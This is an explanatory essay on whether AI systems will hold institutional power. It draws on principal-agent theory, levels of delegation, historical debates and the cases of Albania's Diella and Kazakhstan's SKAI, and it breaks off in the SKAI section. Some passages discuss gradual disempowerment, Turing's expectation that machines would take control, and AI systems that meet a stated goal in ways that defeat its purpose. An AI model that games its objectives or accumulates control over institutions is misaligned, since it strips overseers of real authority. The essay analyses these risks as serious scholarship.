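# Whether AI will hold positions of institutional power, and what drives the delegation of authority to it

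## What does it mean for a machine to hold a position of power?

A position of power is a post in a company, court or government, such as manager, judge, director or minister, whose holder makes decisions that bind other people. Many of these people now work with artificial intelligence (AI). *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) lists hiring, audits, judicial sentencing and fraud detection among the areas where organisations commonly use AI scores. Some people nevertheless believe that machines will never hold the positions themselves. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records one form of this view, which is that AI is only a tool and people will stay in control of it.

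"Holding a position of power" can mean having a right to decide that a law or contract recognises, or it can mean making the choice that determines what happens. If a minister signs whatever the department submits, the minister holds power in the legal sense and the department holds it in the practical sense. AI could therefore come to make a minister's decisions even if no machine is appointed minister.

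### Institutions, offices and delegation

An institution here means a lasting organisation with rules about who may decide what. An office is a position inside it, with rights and duties that pass to each new holder. Offices normally go to human beings, and under the law only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can hold rights and duties in its own name. Software is not ordinarily a legal person, which is a large part of why the claim sounds so safe when it is about titles.

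Power can also mean more than holding office. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts money and control of technologies as power, since both serve a range of goals. A claim about managers and ministers is narrower, because it concerns only who decides on behalf of institutions.

Most such decisions are made by delegation, in which a party with the right to make a decision gives that task to another. Economists call the first party the principal and the second the agent. A company's board is the agent of its shareholders and the principal of its chief executive. An agent in this sense may be a person, a firm or a program. The term "AI agent" is narrower and means an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself, such as sending messages or spending money. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, stress that delegating a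 job involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing the work.

The amount of power transferred depends on discretion, which is a decision-maker's freedom to choose where rules do not settle the matter. A judge who may choose any sentence between two and ten years has a great deal of discretion, while a clerk who must issue a parking permit to anyone with proof of address has almost none. Discretion is different from autonomy, and *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, warns against equating autonomy with delegated authority. A program may run unattended for days without deciding anything important, while a simple scoring formula that runs for a second may determine who gets a loan.

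These definitions don't require the party in charge to be human. The economist Herbert Simon held that a boss has authority over a worker when the worker lets the boss's decisions determine what the worker does, within some range of acceptable orders. A ride-hailing driver who takes the trips that an app assigns fits that description quite well. Such arrangements are usually called algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers.

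### Formal and real authority

Economics has a standard way to distinguish power on paper from power in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the recognised right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over what is decided "real authority". In their examples, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Similarly, a country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

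They argue that the two kinds of authority separate when the agent knows more than the principal. In their model, a principal asks an agent to find a project. The projects all look alike at first, and some are bad enough that nobody would want to pick one blindly. The principal's favourite project would bring her a profit of *B*. The agent's favourite, which may be a different project, would bring the principal *αB* on average, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the agent's interests match the principal's. The principal and the agent each may or may not find out what the projects are worth.

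If the principal finds out, she picks her own favourite and the agent's opinion does not matter. If she learns nothing and the agent comes with a proposal, she has three options. Approving it brings her *αB* on average, doing nothing brings her 0, and choosing another project blindly brings an expected loss. She approves, because

*αB* > 0.

An uninformed principal keeps her right to overrule the agent but doesn't use it, because overruling without information would leave her worse off. The agent therefore has real authority without formal authority. Suppose the principal learns the facts in 20 per cent of cases and the agent in 90 per cent, independently of each other. The agent's choice then prevails when the agent is informed and the principal is not, which happens in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of all cases, although the principal may overrule in every one of them.

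A second result, which matters at least as much for machines, is that the principal spends less effort on finding out for herself the better the agent is. Becoming informed brings her *B* for certain, while relying on an agent who finds a project with probability *e* brings her *αeB* on average. With *α* and *e* both at 0.5, her own knowledge is worth an extra 75 per cent of *B*. With both at 0.9, it is worth only 19 per cent. A more capable and more trustworthy agent gives a sensible principal less reason to check, so real authority shifts towards that agent without anyone deciding that it should.

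Overload and urgency also shift real authority to subordinates. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one who must answer quickly has less time to investigate. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) applies this idea to computers and calls it "real machine authority". If human judgement gets worse as people monitor more situations, the machine eventually decides in effect.

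A principal who expects the agent's proposals to do harm on average will refuse them, since the inequality then fails. Aghion and Tirole note that the principal's complete passivity depends on the payoffs they chose. If one plausible project would lose money, even an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the agent produces evidence that rules that project out. Similarly, an official who cannot judge a machine's proposal may still be able to insist on reasons, if she can verify them.

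A theory about ambitious subordinates can apply to software, even though a program has no career to advance, because *α* measures only how far the proposals serve the principal. Software can fall short for other reasons. Tomašev and colleagues point to systems whose designers gave them an incomplete objective, and to systems that score well on a stated goal in ways that defeat its purpose.

Athey and colleagues put an AI into the model and asked when the principal should give it the final say over a human employee. They assume that any answer the AI finds is the best one for the principal, while the employee's favourite is worth only a fraction *α* of that. If the AI's probability of finding an answer is at least *α* (for example, 60 per cent when the employee's favourite is worth 60 per cent of the best option), the principal always does better to give the AI the final say. Below that point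 the answer depends on the employee's effort, because an employee without the final say has less reason to study the case and may "fall asleep at the wheel". The principal can even profit from a less reliable AI that keeps the employee alert. The model's weakness is the assumption that the AI's answers are the right ones, and Athey and colleagues concede that giving an AI the correct objective remains a challenge.

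### Five levels of delegation

Delegation to a machine comes in degrees. Five are enough to tell the important cases apart:

1. The machine informs.
2. The machine recommends.
3. The machine decides unless a person objects.
4. The machine decides, subject to later appeal.
5. The machine decides finally.

Such lists descend from a scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. The scale's ten steps run from a human who does everything to a computer that acts alone and decides whether to tell anyone. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) recounts that designers had traditionally assigned a task either to the person or to the machine. Intermediate levels were expected to keep the operator involved.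 The list above has a separate level for appeal because institutions, unlike undersea operators, must answer to people such as losing bidders and convicted defendants.

Suppose a town wants to rebuild a bridge and receives bids from three firms, Ash, Birch and Cedar. Albania's government has assigned decisions of this kind to a "virtual minister". On a scale from 0 to 100, Ash scores 100 for price and 50 for quality, Birch 85 and 80, and Cedar 60 and 100. The town's rules require its procurement officer to weigh price against quality but do not fix how heavily. If price counts for 70 per cent, Ash wins. At 50 per cent Birch wins, and at 30 per cent Cedar does. Whoever sets the weights therefore has the discretion to choose the builder.

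At level 1, software condenses the bids into a page of figures and the officer chooses. She has formal authority, and she also has real authority as long as the page gives her what she needs to form a view. If the page left out Birch's good safety record, she would lose some of that real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI advice, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers still sign off on the decisions.

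At level 2 the software sets the weights, ranks the bids and recommends Ash. The award takes effect only if the officer approves it, a requirement known as human sign-off, so she still has formal authority. Who has real authority depends on what she knows. If she has studied the bids and thinks Birch should build the bridge, she overrules the software and has both kinds of authority. If she has forty other tenders on her desk, she is the uninformed principal of the model. She rationally defers to the software, which has then picked the builder. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point observes that people expert enough to audit a machine's output rarely end up working beside it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a further reason for deference.

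At level 3, the contract goes out if the officer does nothing, whereas at level 2 her inaction would have held it up. The software selects Ash, notifies her, and sends out the contract after five days unless she objects. She keeps formal authority, since she can still stop the award, but the software has real authority over every tender that she does not open.

At level 4 the software's award is binding at once, with no officer involved, though Birch can complain to a review board. The software now has the right to make the award, even if the law treats the award as the town's own act because the software is not a legal person. The board has the formal authority to reverse the award, but the software's choice stands whenever nobody appeals, and sometimes when somebody does. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement contingent delegation. The principal can take a decision back, but only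 at a loss, so it does so only when it would lose more by letting the decision stand. If cancelling Ash's contract would cost the town €300,000 and choosing Birch would have been worth €200,000 more, a board that looks only at the money will leave the mistake in place.

At level 5 there is no appeal, and the software has both formal and real authority over who builds the bridge. The town council can still change the system before the next tender.

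How much authority the machine holds at any of these levels depends on who set the weights. If the council had set them, along with every rule for scoring quality, the software would only do the arithmetic and the council would hold the real authority, even at level 5. If a supplier's engineers chose the weights, the supplier holds some of the authority. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) makes the related point that researchers should identify where delegation occurs rather than assume it.

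The officer therefore keeps formal authority over the award through level 3, but she can lose real authority as early as level 2, or even level 1. An institution could have a human sign every decision and still let AI make most of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how this could happen to a whole civilisation, with many delegations, each reasonable by itself, leaving people with formal authority but no effective influence. Losing influence to AI in this way, without any seizure of power, is called gradual disempowerment.

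### What the word "never" runs together

Current AI agents can take on a good deal of this work. METR, an evaluation organisation, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) that public models are rapidly improving in the capabilities relevant to AI research and development, and that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original data, the length of the tasks leading models could complete, measured by how long they take people, doubled every four months. The models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. For example, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Consumer products already take on what OpenAI's *Bringing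 dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) calls "ongoing responsibilities", though in one of its examples the assistant starts a refund request only once the user approves, which is level 2.

Whether machines will "never" hold power is three questions, one of which is whether they can. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith say no in their book on why machines will never rule the world. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. Their argument is about machines that surpass human intelligence. The software in the bridge tender doesn't need to do that to have real authority; it only needs to have more information about the bids than the officer does.

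Whether people will give machines power depends on costs, competition, law and habit as well as on the machines' ability. Bales notes that many people, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, doubt that AI will gain power.

Whether people should do so is a further question. On the Future of Life Institute's *human control principle* page, John Havens of the engineers' association IEEE says that humans need to stay in the loop until systems can show that leaving humans out is beneficial more often than not. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* accepts independent judges choosing to use AI as a tool, but opposes automating the decisions of a central authority. Answering "no" to this question does not predict what institutions will do, since they often do what they should not. Nor does a "yes" to the first question mean that anyone will appoint a machine.

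## Why do some people say machines will never hold power?

Some people who say "never" believe that machines cannot do the work of a manager or a judge. Others believe that people should not hand that work over, or that nobody in charge would be foolish enough to do so. Events can disprove a prediction about what machines can do or what people will do, but the view that people should not hand the work over is a moral judgement, which may be correct even if they do it anyway.

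### Machines cannot do the job

In 1967 the management writer Peter Drucker argued in McKinsey Quarterly's *The manager and the moron* that the computer "makes no decisions; it only carries out orders". He called it a moron and thought its stupidity was a strength, because its owner has to work out exactly what he wants. He reasoned that a computer can only handle what people can quantify, and that people cannot quantify what they cannot define. In his view, much of what matters to a senior manager is hard to define, above all people and the world outside the firm. He therefore assigned routine work to the computer, which would let a manager control the business in ten minutes a day instead of five hours and spend the rest of the time thinking.

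This line between routine and thinking shifts over time. Drucker himself wrote that even a work of genius becomes routine once someone has thought it through and systematised it, after which a shipping clerk or a computer can do it. Machine learning has since weakened even that condition, because a program can learn a task from examples without anyone defining it. In the bridge tender, software could infer how heavily to weigh price against quality from a thousand past awards, including awards by officers who could not have explained their choices. People would still choose the examples and the measure of success, so part of Drucker's point still holds.

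McKinsey Quarterly's *Manager and machine* later quoted Drucker's verdict to show how much had changed, and listed architecture, aviation, law, medicine and petroleum geology as fields where computers were replacing skilled practitioners. Other writers have appealed to judgement instead. Drucker Forum's *Management* asks whether computers exercise any judgement or just do what people tell them. Zócalo Public Square's *Why Artificial Intelligence Won’t Replace CEOs* concedes that Drucker misread the computer, but holds that a manager's instinct matters more as the amount of information grows. That may be true, but an overloaded manager is also the most likely to approve whatever the software proposes.

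If "judgement" means whatever machines have not yet mastered, no evidence could refute the argument. A fair test would give a program and experienced managers the same decisions, none with an agreed formula, and have assessors compare the results without knowing who produced them. If the program did as well as the managers, that would refute Drucker. METR's disappointment with the evaluations that AI models designed suggests that his argument still has some merit for the models of 2026, but it is little evidence about later ones.

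The mathematician Alan Turing objected to this kind of inference before Drucker made it. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a lecture he gave in Manchester in about 1951, Turing questioned the common claim that "you cannot make a machine to think for you". Many people thought this was proved by the fact that most commercial machines did one job over and over. Turing replied that mathematical logicians already knew of theoretically possible machines that would do something very close to thinking.

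In law, the appeal to human judgement is awkward for judges. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato's *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges* asks whether the law or the judge's inclinations decide a case, given how good judges are at rationalising their results. Its test is whether anyone could program a computer to take over the judicial function. A working program would mean that the law had been settling cases all along. If nobody could write one, something about the individual judge was settling them, and a losing party might reasonably want to know what it was. Machines are least able to replace judges in the cases where judges have the most discretion and the most power.

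### People should not give machines the job

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that people should not yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the central passage of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in which he accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and may even get some of them right, but objects that they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Weizenbaum had written the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and was disturbed that users believed it was intelligent.

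In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) argued that a computer's intelligence would always remain alien in some range of human affairs, because it would learn about the world through experiences unlike a human being's. He nevertheless saw no limit to the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. A program might know every sentencing statute, for instance, and still not grasp what a year in prison means to the parent of a small child.

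He also feared that a patient whose therapist is a machine would come to see himself as a mere object. When critics asked what could be wrong with such therapy if it cured people, he answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, while harming the patient. A defendant whom a program sends to prison might also come to see himself as an object.

John McCarthy, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book, and the two argued over a draft of the review. According to the book, McCarthy had once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) denied that unusual experience prevents understanding. His counterexample was people who can neither see nor hear but form a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. It shows that a mind can do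 without much of the usual input. But deafblind people have human bodies and needs, and other people raise them, so the example does not settle whether software could form such a view.

McCarthy's answer on lobotomy was better. He wrote that an operation that destroys essential parts of a personality is no cure, so the damage already counts against it. By the same reasoning, people should judge a computer therapist like any other treatment, by testing whether it works and what side effects it has, though he thought it too early to build one. In the courts, this would mean that no objection would remain to a program whose sentences were better than a judge's in every respect, including their effect on how defendants see themselves. Weizenbaum would still have objected. The two disagreed about whether it matters who makes a decision once all its effects have been counted.

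Weizenbaum's case also depends on which human decision-makers one compares the machine with. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, raised the comparison between the worst of them and the best programs. A program without wisdom looks unacceptable next to a wise judge, but the choice is harder when the judge is lazy or prejudiced.

Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) still set no limit on how well a program might come to understand people, though he called this "just an opinion" and compared the dispute to one about whether humanity will ever reach other galaxies. He worried little that somebody would trust a program too much, because he expected events to correct the mistake, as they correct other kinds of overconfidence, such as overconfidence in the seals on rocket boosters. Everyone can see when a seal fails, but an excessive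 prison sentence or a wrongly refused promotion looks much like a correct decision, so a court or a firm could go on trusting a bad program for years.

A different moral argument rests on accountability. Its best-known statement is a training slide attributed to IBM and dated 1979. According to the slide, "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. The slide's origin is uncertain. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, Willison (2025) relays an account that someone found the page among their father's work papers and that a flood later destroyed it. IBM's archives could not find a copy. Branch offices apparently often produced their own material, so the slide may reflect one office's opinion rather than company policy.

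The slide's conclusion also depends on the premise that only those who can be held accountable should make management decisions. There are good reasons to accept this premise. A manager who may lose her job over a bad decision has a reason to be careful, and a worker she dismisses unfairly has someone to complain about.

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley replies that people already hold computers to far higher standards than they hold each other, and can monitor and correct them far more invasively. He imagines a company that learns a few of its 20 million employees gave customers terrible advice, and decides to kill all 20 million and hire better ones. No employer could do that, but a developer can withdraw a faulty model and replace every copy. Masley admits that society cannot punish a computer, but he regards punishment as only a means to a goal.

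If the goal is better decisions, he has a good case. But the dismissed worker also wants something like an explanation, an apology or back pay, which replacing the software doesn't provide. Her employer can provide these whether a person or a program made the decision. Accountability therefore requires someone to answer for a decision, but not necessarily whoever made it. A firm could follow the slide exactly by having a manager sign and answer for every dismissal its software selects, and the software would still have real authority over who is dismissed. If workers under such systems got explanations and remedies for mistakes as often as workers under human managers do, the slide's argument would lose most of its force.

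The slide's argument is that nobody can blame a computer, but Pope Leo XIV worries that people will blame it and the humans behind it will escape blame. In August 2026 he told Catholic legislators that human dignity and AI together posed "one of the defining questions of our age" (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026). On 30 October, according to Catholic World News (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, October 2026), he warned AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

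One possible reply to Leo is that companies are already legal persons, and courts can still convict directors who commit crimes. But companies also shield their owners from many debts, so the comparison partly supports him. Evidence against his argument would have to come from a legal system that gave AI personhood and still traced responsibility to people as easily as before.

Even if these moral arguments are sound, it does not follow that machines will never hold power. Practice since the 1970s has also tended to go against them. Weizenbaum wanted to keep computers out of judicial sentencing, but Athey and colleagues find that AI scores are now commonly used there, though informing a judge is far short of passing sentence. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) observes that organisations increasingly use computers for high-stakes decisions despite the slide's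 warning.

People who make such arguments seldom mean them as forecasts. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* describes how Weizenbaum saw people giving power to computer systems and their operators, and accused his university colleagues of helping. Leo told the scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known and that the world now needs institutions to put them into practice. He would have no need to ask for those institutions if he were sure that machines would never gain power.

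### People will not hand over control

The psychologist Steven Pinker's 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* argues that norms, laws and institutions determine what a society does with its machines, and that a moral conviction can change the outcome if enough people act on it. This is the centre of his case against fears of AI. Britain jailed the philosopher Bertrand Russell for his pacifism when the most advanced means of communication was the wireless, whereas today's most technologically advanced countries tend to be the freest. Pinker also recalls Weizenbaum telling his class in 1976 not to work on speech recognition, because its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Engineers built it anyway, and millions of people now use it to dictate messages, which Weizenbaum had not foreseen.

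Pinker argues that being intelligent is different from wanting to dominate. People want both knowledge and power because they evolved in competition with one another, and a machine need not share that history. Even a machine that did want power would depend on people to build its processors and connect it to the world. He also finds it absurd that people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI would be stupid enough to give it "control of the universe" without testing it. Engineers develop technology step by step and test it before use. He credits this culture of safety with cutting deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents by more than 95 per cent from their peaks.

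Pinker's argument is a strong one against a sudden and total handover, but most delegation is gradual and partial. A procurement department that lets software rank bids hands over only one task, yet the software can determine who builds a bridge without any wish to dominate. Careful testing can even speed up delegation, because a good result gives the department a reason to let the software decide more. Pinker's argument therefore supports a forecast of cautious delegation rather than none.

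The accident record is also only partly reassuring. By Pinker's own account, Western societies around 1900 tolerated shocking rates of death and mutilation, and governments and engineers made machines safer by learning from accident statistics. People adopted the machines while they were still dangerous, and could make them safer later because deaths are easy to count. Nobody keeps comparable statistics on unfair dismissals or badly chosen contractors.

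Pinker's description of the technology is also dated. In 2019 he described AI systems as confined to problems that need no stepwise or abstract reasoning, but today's AI agents carry out long software tasks with many steps. If an institution gave a poorly tested system binding authority over people, that would be direct evidence against his confidence in testing, even if the damage fell far short of catastrophe.

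Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, made a simpler version of the argument. In a remark quoted by Scientific American, he suggested that humans would notice a takeover and then "go about turning these computers off". They probably would, but it is less clear whether they would notice a gradual change, such as an office approving 80 per cent of its software's recommendations one year, 90 per cent the next and 99 per cent the year after.

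Another reason to expect no handover is that people who hold power like to keep it. Ministers and chief executives enjoy their pay, status and influence, and they have a large say in whether anyone replaces them. They can also defend the laws that reserve offices for humans. Turing expected similar resistance from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but thought their fear was probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

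The argument that people in power won't give it up is persuasive about titles but weaker about real authority. A minister who lets software decide ten thousand licence applications keeps her office and gives up only the paperwork. She may gain power if the software replaces officials who used to resist her. The people who lose discretion are usually subordinates, who don't make the choice. Competition from rivals can also force people to delegate when they would rather not, as the researcher Kaj Sotala argues.

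Leaders also sometimes give up formal authority. In 1997 the British government handed the power to set interest rates to the Bank of England, although ministers could have kept it. The case refutes the general rule that those in power never give it up voluntarily. It does not show that leaders would do the same for a machine, because the recipients were people and Parliament can take the power back.

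Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more detailed reason to expect continued human control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without needing drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. It counts even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal. They expect AI to spread slowly through work where mistakes are costly, because organisations take time to adapt. As machines take over more tasks, they predict, a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to operating machines. In a restatement later that year, they stressed that AI affects the world when people deploy it, not when developers build it, which leaves many points at which to intervene.

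This argument fits institutions better than Pinker's because it is about how ordinary organisations adopt tools. It also allows for forms of control other than a person checking each output, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. A town that capped the value of the contracts its software awards and audited one in fifty would keep a good deal of real authority without reading most of the bids.

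The comparison with earlier technology is weaker. Unlike electricity, AI can make decisions such as court verdicts. People whose job is to control AI could also have formal authority but little real influence. The phrase "can and should" combines a prediction with a recommendation, and only the prediction is relevant to what will happen. Human control can be measured by how often controllers catch and reverse wrong decisions. If they rarely did so, and the organisations employing them prospered anyway, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about control even if every controller kept their job.

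### Turing's opposite expectation

Turing drew the opposite conclusion in the same Manchester lecture. He said that once machines began to think, they would soon surpass people's "feeble powers", since they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. At some stage, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He cited *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, whose characters destroy their machines because they fear being ruled by them.

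Turing's "therefore" doesn't follow, because being better at something does not by itself bring control. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without gaining authority over anyone. Aghion and Tirole's model offers one way that greater ability could lead to control. Turing's intellectuals, struggling to keep up with the machines' output, would be in the position of the model's uninformed principal. But the model gives the machines only real authority, and only in institutions that ask them for proposals.

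Forecasts on Turing's side have failed before. The economist Herbert Simon expected that by 1985 machines would be technically able to do any job in an organisation. Turing named no date, so no particular year can prove him wrong, but it would count heavily against him if machines clearly outperformed officials for a long period and the officials still made the decisions. The claim that machines will never hold power is much easier to refute because, taken literally, a single machine in office would disprove it.

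## Has any AI been appointed to an office?

Albania and Kazakhstan have each announced that an AI has been appointed to an office. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as a member of his cabinet. That year Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund also gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board. Albania's Constitutional Court has since ruled that Diella is not legally a minister, and Kazakhstan's financial regulator says that SKAI's appointment breaks the law. Elsewhere, firms, governments and campaigners have given software various lesser titles.

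### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's portal for public services, where it answered questions and guided people through applications. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's digital systems and reports to the prime minister, developed it with Microsoft. On 11 September 2025 Rama put it in charge of public procurement (the state's purchasing from private firms), which has a reputation for corruption in Albania. He promised to move decisions on tenders from the ministries "into the hands of Diella", IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* reported.

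Taken literally, that is at least level 4, but the legal documents granted far less. Diella was not on the list when President Bajram Begaj approved the new 16-member cabinet, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The president instead gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, meaning a human being. The decree therefore added to Rama's duties without giving the software any office or powers.

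Rama played a video of the avatar, a woman in traditional dress, to parliament on 18 September. In its three-minute speech, the avatar said that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Opposition lawmakers banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Semini (2025) reported in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* that the opposition then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. Approving the programme did not make the avatar a minister.

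Rama is clearly responsible for Diella as a project, but it is less clear who would answer for a particular bad award. Anliker reports in the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung that critics fear politicians or officials will blame the software for corruption. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes one observer's joke about the same risk: "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot." Pope Leo raised this worry about giving AI legal personhood, but Diella shows that it can arise without personhood, because a minister only needs to claim plausibly that the software made the decision.

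Rama has argued that Diella cannot favour its relatives because it has no cousins, but the people who program it do have relatives. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, though the case had produced no indictments by August 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella's development was not among the suspect contracts, so the allegations don't show that anyone has tampered with it, but they undermine the argument that software is incorruptible because it has no interests of its own. If an agency chose the criteria for ranking bids, the agency's interests would matter, and outsiders would need to see the criteria to check them, but Diella's code is not public.

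### Why the Constitutional Court left the decrees in force

Thirty-nine lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul one passage in the decree that appointed Rama and another in the decree that appointed his cabinet. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges rejected the request.

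In the same decision, the court held that using AI cannot change who exercises public powers or who answers for them. It said that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace such powers. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the announcement in full. The two parts of the decision seem at first to conflict, because a court that believes AI cannot hold public power might be expected to strike down the appointment of an AI minister.

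They are consistent because the court may hear only certain kinds of case, and it found that this was none of them. It can review whether general rules comply with the constitution, but it concluded that the disputed wording affected only the prime minister and did not itself create any power or public body. It can settle disputes between branches of the state over who holds a power, but the lawmakers had no standing to bring one because they were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by it. It can also review whether a constitutional office-holder, such as a minister, is eligible and properly appointed, but it found that there was no office-holder to review, whatever the decrees called Diella.

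The decrees survived largely because they had given Diella no power that the court could take away. Suppose a town council names its accounting software "treasurer". A court might let the appointment stand because software cannot be a treasurer, so the title gives it no power. For the same reason, the town's bank should refuse a payment that only the software has approved. The court never held that a machine may be a minister, although the headline of Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) could be read as reporting an endorsement.

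The reasoned judgment, which the court published on 9 November, describes the virtual minister as a program without a body, legal capacity or rights of its own. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court regards Diella as a tool for processing data in public tenders. It is not a ministry either, because it has no organisation, property or legal liability of its own. The constitutional rules on who may become a minister and what other posts a minister may hold therefore do not apply to it. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the passages as unconstitutional.

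A drawback of the majority's approach is that treating the title as legally empty left the prime minister free to keep using it and left Diella outside the rules that constrain officials. The ruling also covers only formal authority. It would not stop a procurement officer from approving whatever Diella recommended, since the officer would still be exercising the power. A losing bidder who could prove that software had awarded a contract on its own would probably have a better case than the lawmakers did, because the court's principle would then count against the government.

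### Has Diella decided any tender?

There is no good evidence that Diella, Albania's "virtual minister", makes real decisions. In October 2025 DW found no sign that it did, and the computing specialist Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot". Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that it was still a chatbot in February 2026. In August IntelliNews wrote that Diella would "eventually" help to evaluate tenders.

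The most telling evidence is a speech Rama gave on 17 November 2026 to present a new system of centralised purchasing. The government's Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* gives the speech, in which he said that the government was now ready to start work on a new electronic procurement system, for which Diella was being prepared. The speech was full of procurement statistics, and if Diella had already decided any tenders, Rama would very likely have mentioned them, because he had every reason to publicise them.

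In December 2025, however, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and more impartial, according to Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, which summarises a New York Times report and describes assessing bids as something Diella was still expected to do. Albanian procurement may well have improved for other reasons. Rama says the share of procedures without competition fell from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the last full year, and nearly all of that period came before Diella existed.

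It is unclear when the software will start work on tenders. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. In the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), from October, she instead promises a start "within autumn". The later date is more believable because Rama was announcing the start of construction in mid-November.

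Some of the work his plan assigns to the software is clerical. Diella would assemble a virtual file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer had to collect certificates before bidding. But Rama also wants Diella to oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of maximum budgets and the evaluation of bids, which all involve a lot of discretion. In the bridge tender, a specification that demanded a type of span only Ash could build would decide the winner before the officer opened any bids.

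The government says that humans will still make the decisions. Diella would then work at level 2 at most, well below what Rama promised in 2025. But if busy officials accept Diella's specifications and scores, the new plan could give it more real authority than the cabinet title did.

For now Diella is at level 1, and as minister it acts mostly as a spokesperson. In a headline, Albania's public broadcaster credited "Minister Diella" with presenting the purchasing reform (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join it in procurement, according to *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026).

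### SKAI's vote in Kazakhstan

The case that SKAI has taken part in decisions is stronger. Samruk-Kazyna gave it a board seat with voting rights in 2025. The fund holds the Kazakh state's stakes in many of the country's largest companies, so its board matters a great deal to the economy. Birchall (2026) reports in *Bots in the boardroom* that the fund's chief executive says SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting.

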